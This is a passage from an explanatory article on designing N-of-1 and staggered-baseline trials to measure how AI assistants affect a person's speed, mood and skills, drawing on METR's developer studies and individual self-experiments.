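| Measured result | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers were slower with AI but still believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Anyone who judges an assistant by how much it seems to help could make the same mistake. However, AI did not slow the developers down on the tasks where they had expected it to save the most time, so they had some idea of which tasks suited it.

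The study can be read as 16 N-of-1 trials, most of them tiny. Developers completed between two and 28 tasks each. The overall interval implies that task times still varied widely after the researchers adjusted for expected difficulty, with a standard deviation of about 0.62 on a logarithmic scale. With that much noise, if the estimate for the developer with 28 tasks had matched the average of 19% slower, its interval would have run from about 25% faster to 88% slower.

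Becker and colleagues estimate that AI slowed 12 of the 16 developers (75%). But even if AI had slowed every developer by exactly 19%, only about 11 would have looked slower, because of chance variation. The estimate is therefore not evidence that AI helped some developers and hindered others, although it may have.

Estimates based on one person can be fragile. The only participant who reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might help. After publication, a second developer reported having used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. This developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks moved the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

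The researchers also point out that developers who use AI a lot may lose some of their unaided skill. They would then gain more from AI in a later experiment because they had become slower without it. A growing benefit from the assistant could therefore be a sign of the harm the accountant fears. She can find out only by checking whether her unaided scores have fallen.

### When people refuse to go without AI

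METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI made the most difference. The accountant could bias her own trial in the same way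 by postponing her hardest work until a day when she has the assistant.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving developers fixed tasks. It might also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. That would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but the study would then compare groups of developers and could no longer compare the same developer with and without AI.

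*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 25% for the developer with the largest gain. Even if everyone gained equally, chance would make some estimates higher than others, so the 25% is weak evidence that this developer differs from the rest.

Tools have improved since early 2025, so the slowdown measured then is out of date. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though some colleagues disagree. The estimate is based on a company total and economic assumptions, so it doesn't show which researchers gained. Still, a developer who tested herself in early 2025 would have had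 good reason to repeat the test a year later.

### Developers who test themselves

Mike Judge, a developer with 25 years' experience, thought AI made him about 25% faster until he read METR's first study. He then tested himself, as he describes in *Where's the Shovelware* (2025). Before each task, he estimated how long it would take by hand and flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI. He then recorded when he started and finished. Kling quotes this method in *AI and Software Productivity*.

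*Where's the Shovelware* reports that Judge's median result after six weeks was 21% slower with AI, close to METR's average. The difference was not statistically significant, and he calculated that he would need another four months of data to tell whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down. He was confident only that AI had not doubled his speed.

Six weeks of data can't show much more than that. If Judge's tasks varied as much as those of METR's developers, he would have needed about 25 tasks for a good chance of detecting a doubling of speed, but about 330 to detect a slowdown of 21%. The match between his result and METR's figure is therefore partly luck. He had also just read a study in which AI slowed people down, which may have affected how he worked.

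*Cognitive Offloading in AI-Assisted Coding* describes a self-experiment on outcomes closer to the accountant's. A developer alternated between AI-assisted and manual coding for seven days to compare their effects on cognitive offloading, critical thinking and learning. The days alternated in a fixed order, starting with AI, so every manual day came straight after an AI day, whose after-effects could have worsened the manual day's results. Even if the developer had chosen the four AI days at random, there would have been only 35 possible schedules, and the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value would have been 2/35, or about 0.06. Daily alternation is also poorly suited to measuring learning, because what the developer learns on one day carries over to the next.

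### Outcomes that reverse and outcomes that last

Mirza and colleagues recommend N-of-1 trials for treatments that start and stop working quickly. Liang and Recht add that standard designs need a roughly constant baseline, which is why doctors have mainly used them for chronic conditions and fast-acting drugs. Some effects of AI assistants meet these conditions much better than others.

| Outcome | What probably happens when the assistant is taken away | Design |
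|---|---|---|
| Speed and effort on a task | They change at once | A coin toss for each task or day |
| Mood | It returns to normal within hours or days | Longer periods, with a washout |
| Beliefs | A persuasive argument stays in memory | One switch |
| Skill | It recovers slowly or only in part | One switch |
| Habits, such as checking answers | They may last for weeks or longer | One switch |

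Reasoning belongs in more than one row. The assistant might leave the accountant less alert at five o'clock, which a night's sleep would fix. It might also gradually weaken her ability to reason. An alternating trial could detect the first effect but would almost completely miss the second.

Suppose each day with the assistant permanently lowers her ability by half a point. After 50 pairs of days, she has lost 25 points. But because the loss persists on days without the assistant, the two days of a pair differ by only a quarter of a point on average. With a standard error of 2 points, the trial would almost certainly show no clear effect despite her 25-point loss. A graph of her scores over time would show the fall, but not that the assistant caused it.

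### Expectations and changing models

Unlike the asthma patient, who could not tell theophylline from a placebo, the accountant will always know whether she has her assistant, and knowing can be enough to produce an effect. Mirza and colleagues describe seven patients who seemed to get muscle pain from cholesterol-lowering statins. In N-of-1 trials against a placebo, none had any detectable symptoms from the drug. If the accountant believes that the assistant dulls her mind, she may concentrate harder on the days without it. An objective test removes some of this bias but doesn't control how hard she tries.

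Blinding is easier when both conditions include an assistant. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues, 2026) proposes trials in which one user alternates between versions of an AI system, for example with and without memory or with a formal and a casual style. A company could switch versions without telling the user which was active, if she had agreed to the trial. The paper suggests measuring satisfaction, task success and engagement. A trial that picked the version each user found most satisfying could pick one that flatters her, so it would need to measure her reasoning separately.

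If a company updates its model halfway through the trial, pairing the days protects the comparison, because both days of nearly every pair use the same version. But the result would still average the effects of two models, as in a group trial, so the accountant should record the version every day and, if she can, use a service that lets her keep the same one.

### Trials that might cause harm

A researcher can more easily ask someone to risk a bad afternoon than a lasting loss of skill. Some outcomes are too serious to provoke at all, and Mehta and colleagues concluded that delusions are among them.

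Asking an existing user to take breaks is usually safer than asking someone to start, but it can also do harm. A person who relies on an assistant for company may feel worse without it, and an employee may miss a deadline. Participants therefore need to be able to stop at any time, as the asthma patient did. Methods that allow early looks at the data let a researcher end the trial as soon as there is good evidence of harm. In 1984, one group of medical researchers based the length of each period on side effects, deterioration and the patient's own preference.

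### Staggered baselines

If an effect doesn't reverse, a person can go through the change only once. For this reason, according to Daza, psychologists and educational researchers often use designs with a single switch. They measure the person repeatedly both before the switch (the baseline phase) and after it.

One switch in one person is weak evidence, because something else may have happened at the same time. Staggering the switches across several people removes much of this problem. Suppose four accountants at the same firm take an unaided reasoning test every week from January, and one of them starts using an AI assistant in each of weeks 5, 9, 13 and 17, in random order. If the assistant lowers their scores, each person's scores will fall after their own start date, whereas a busy tax season would lower everyone's scores in the same weeks.

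Randomisation inference works here too. There are 24 ways to assign four people to four start dates. If the actual order fits the predicted pattern of falling scores better than the other 23, the one-sided *p*-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. With three people, it could not be lower than 1/6. The conclusion is that the assistant affects at least some people like these. Each person switches only once, so the evidence about any one of them is much weaker.

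The accountant could get evidence about herself by staggering the start of AI use across her skills instead of across people. She might list four skills she uses at work, such as estimating costs and spotting errors in a ledger, and test herself on all of them every week without help. She would then hand them over to the assistant one at a time, in random order. If each skill declined only after she had stopped practising it, tiredness or ageing would be an unlikely explanation. The design fails if the skills depend on one another, because handing over one would also weaken the rest. It also works poorly for slow declines, which have no clear starting point and may take longer to appear than the gap between switches.

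A user who already spends three hours a day with her assistant can no longer measure her skills as they were before it could affect them. She could instead stop using it for one skill at a time and see whether each skill improves with practice. But practice may improve a skill whether or not the assistant had weakened it, so an improvement would not show that the assistant had caused a decline.

Companies sometimes introduce tools in a similar way. Wix Engineering, the software team at a website-building company, gave the coding tool Claude Code to 21 volunteers, then to further groups in other countries and with different experience. The team compared each person with their own previous 90 days and with similar colleagues who used Cursor. Because the groups started at different times, a single event is less likely to explain the results. But the volunteers may have been unusually keen, and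 the team measured output such as lines of code changed. To find out whether the developers' own skills changed, the team would have had to test them without the tool before and after they started using it.
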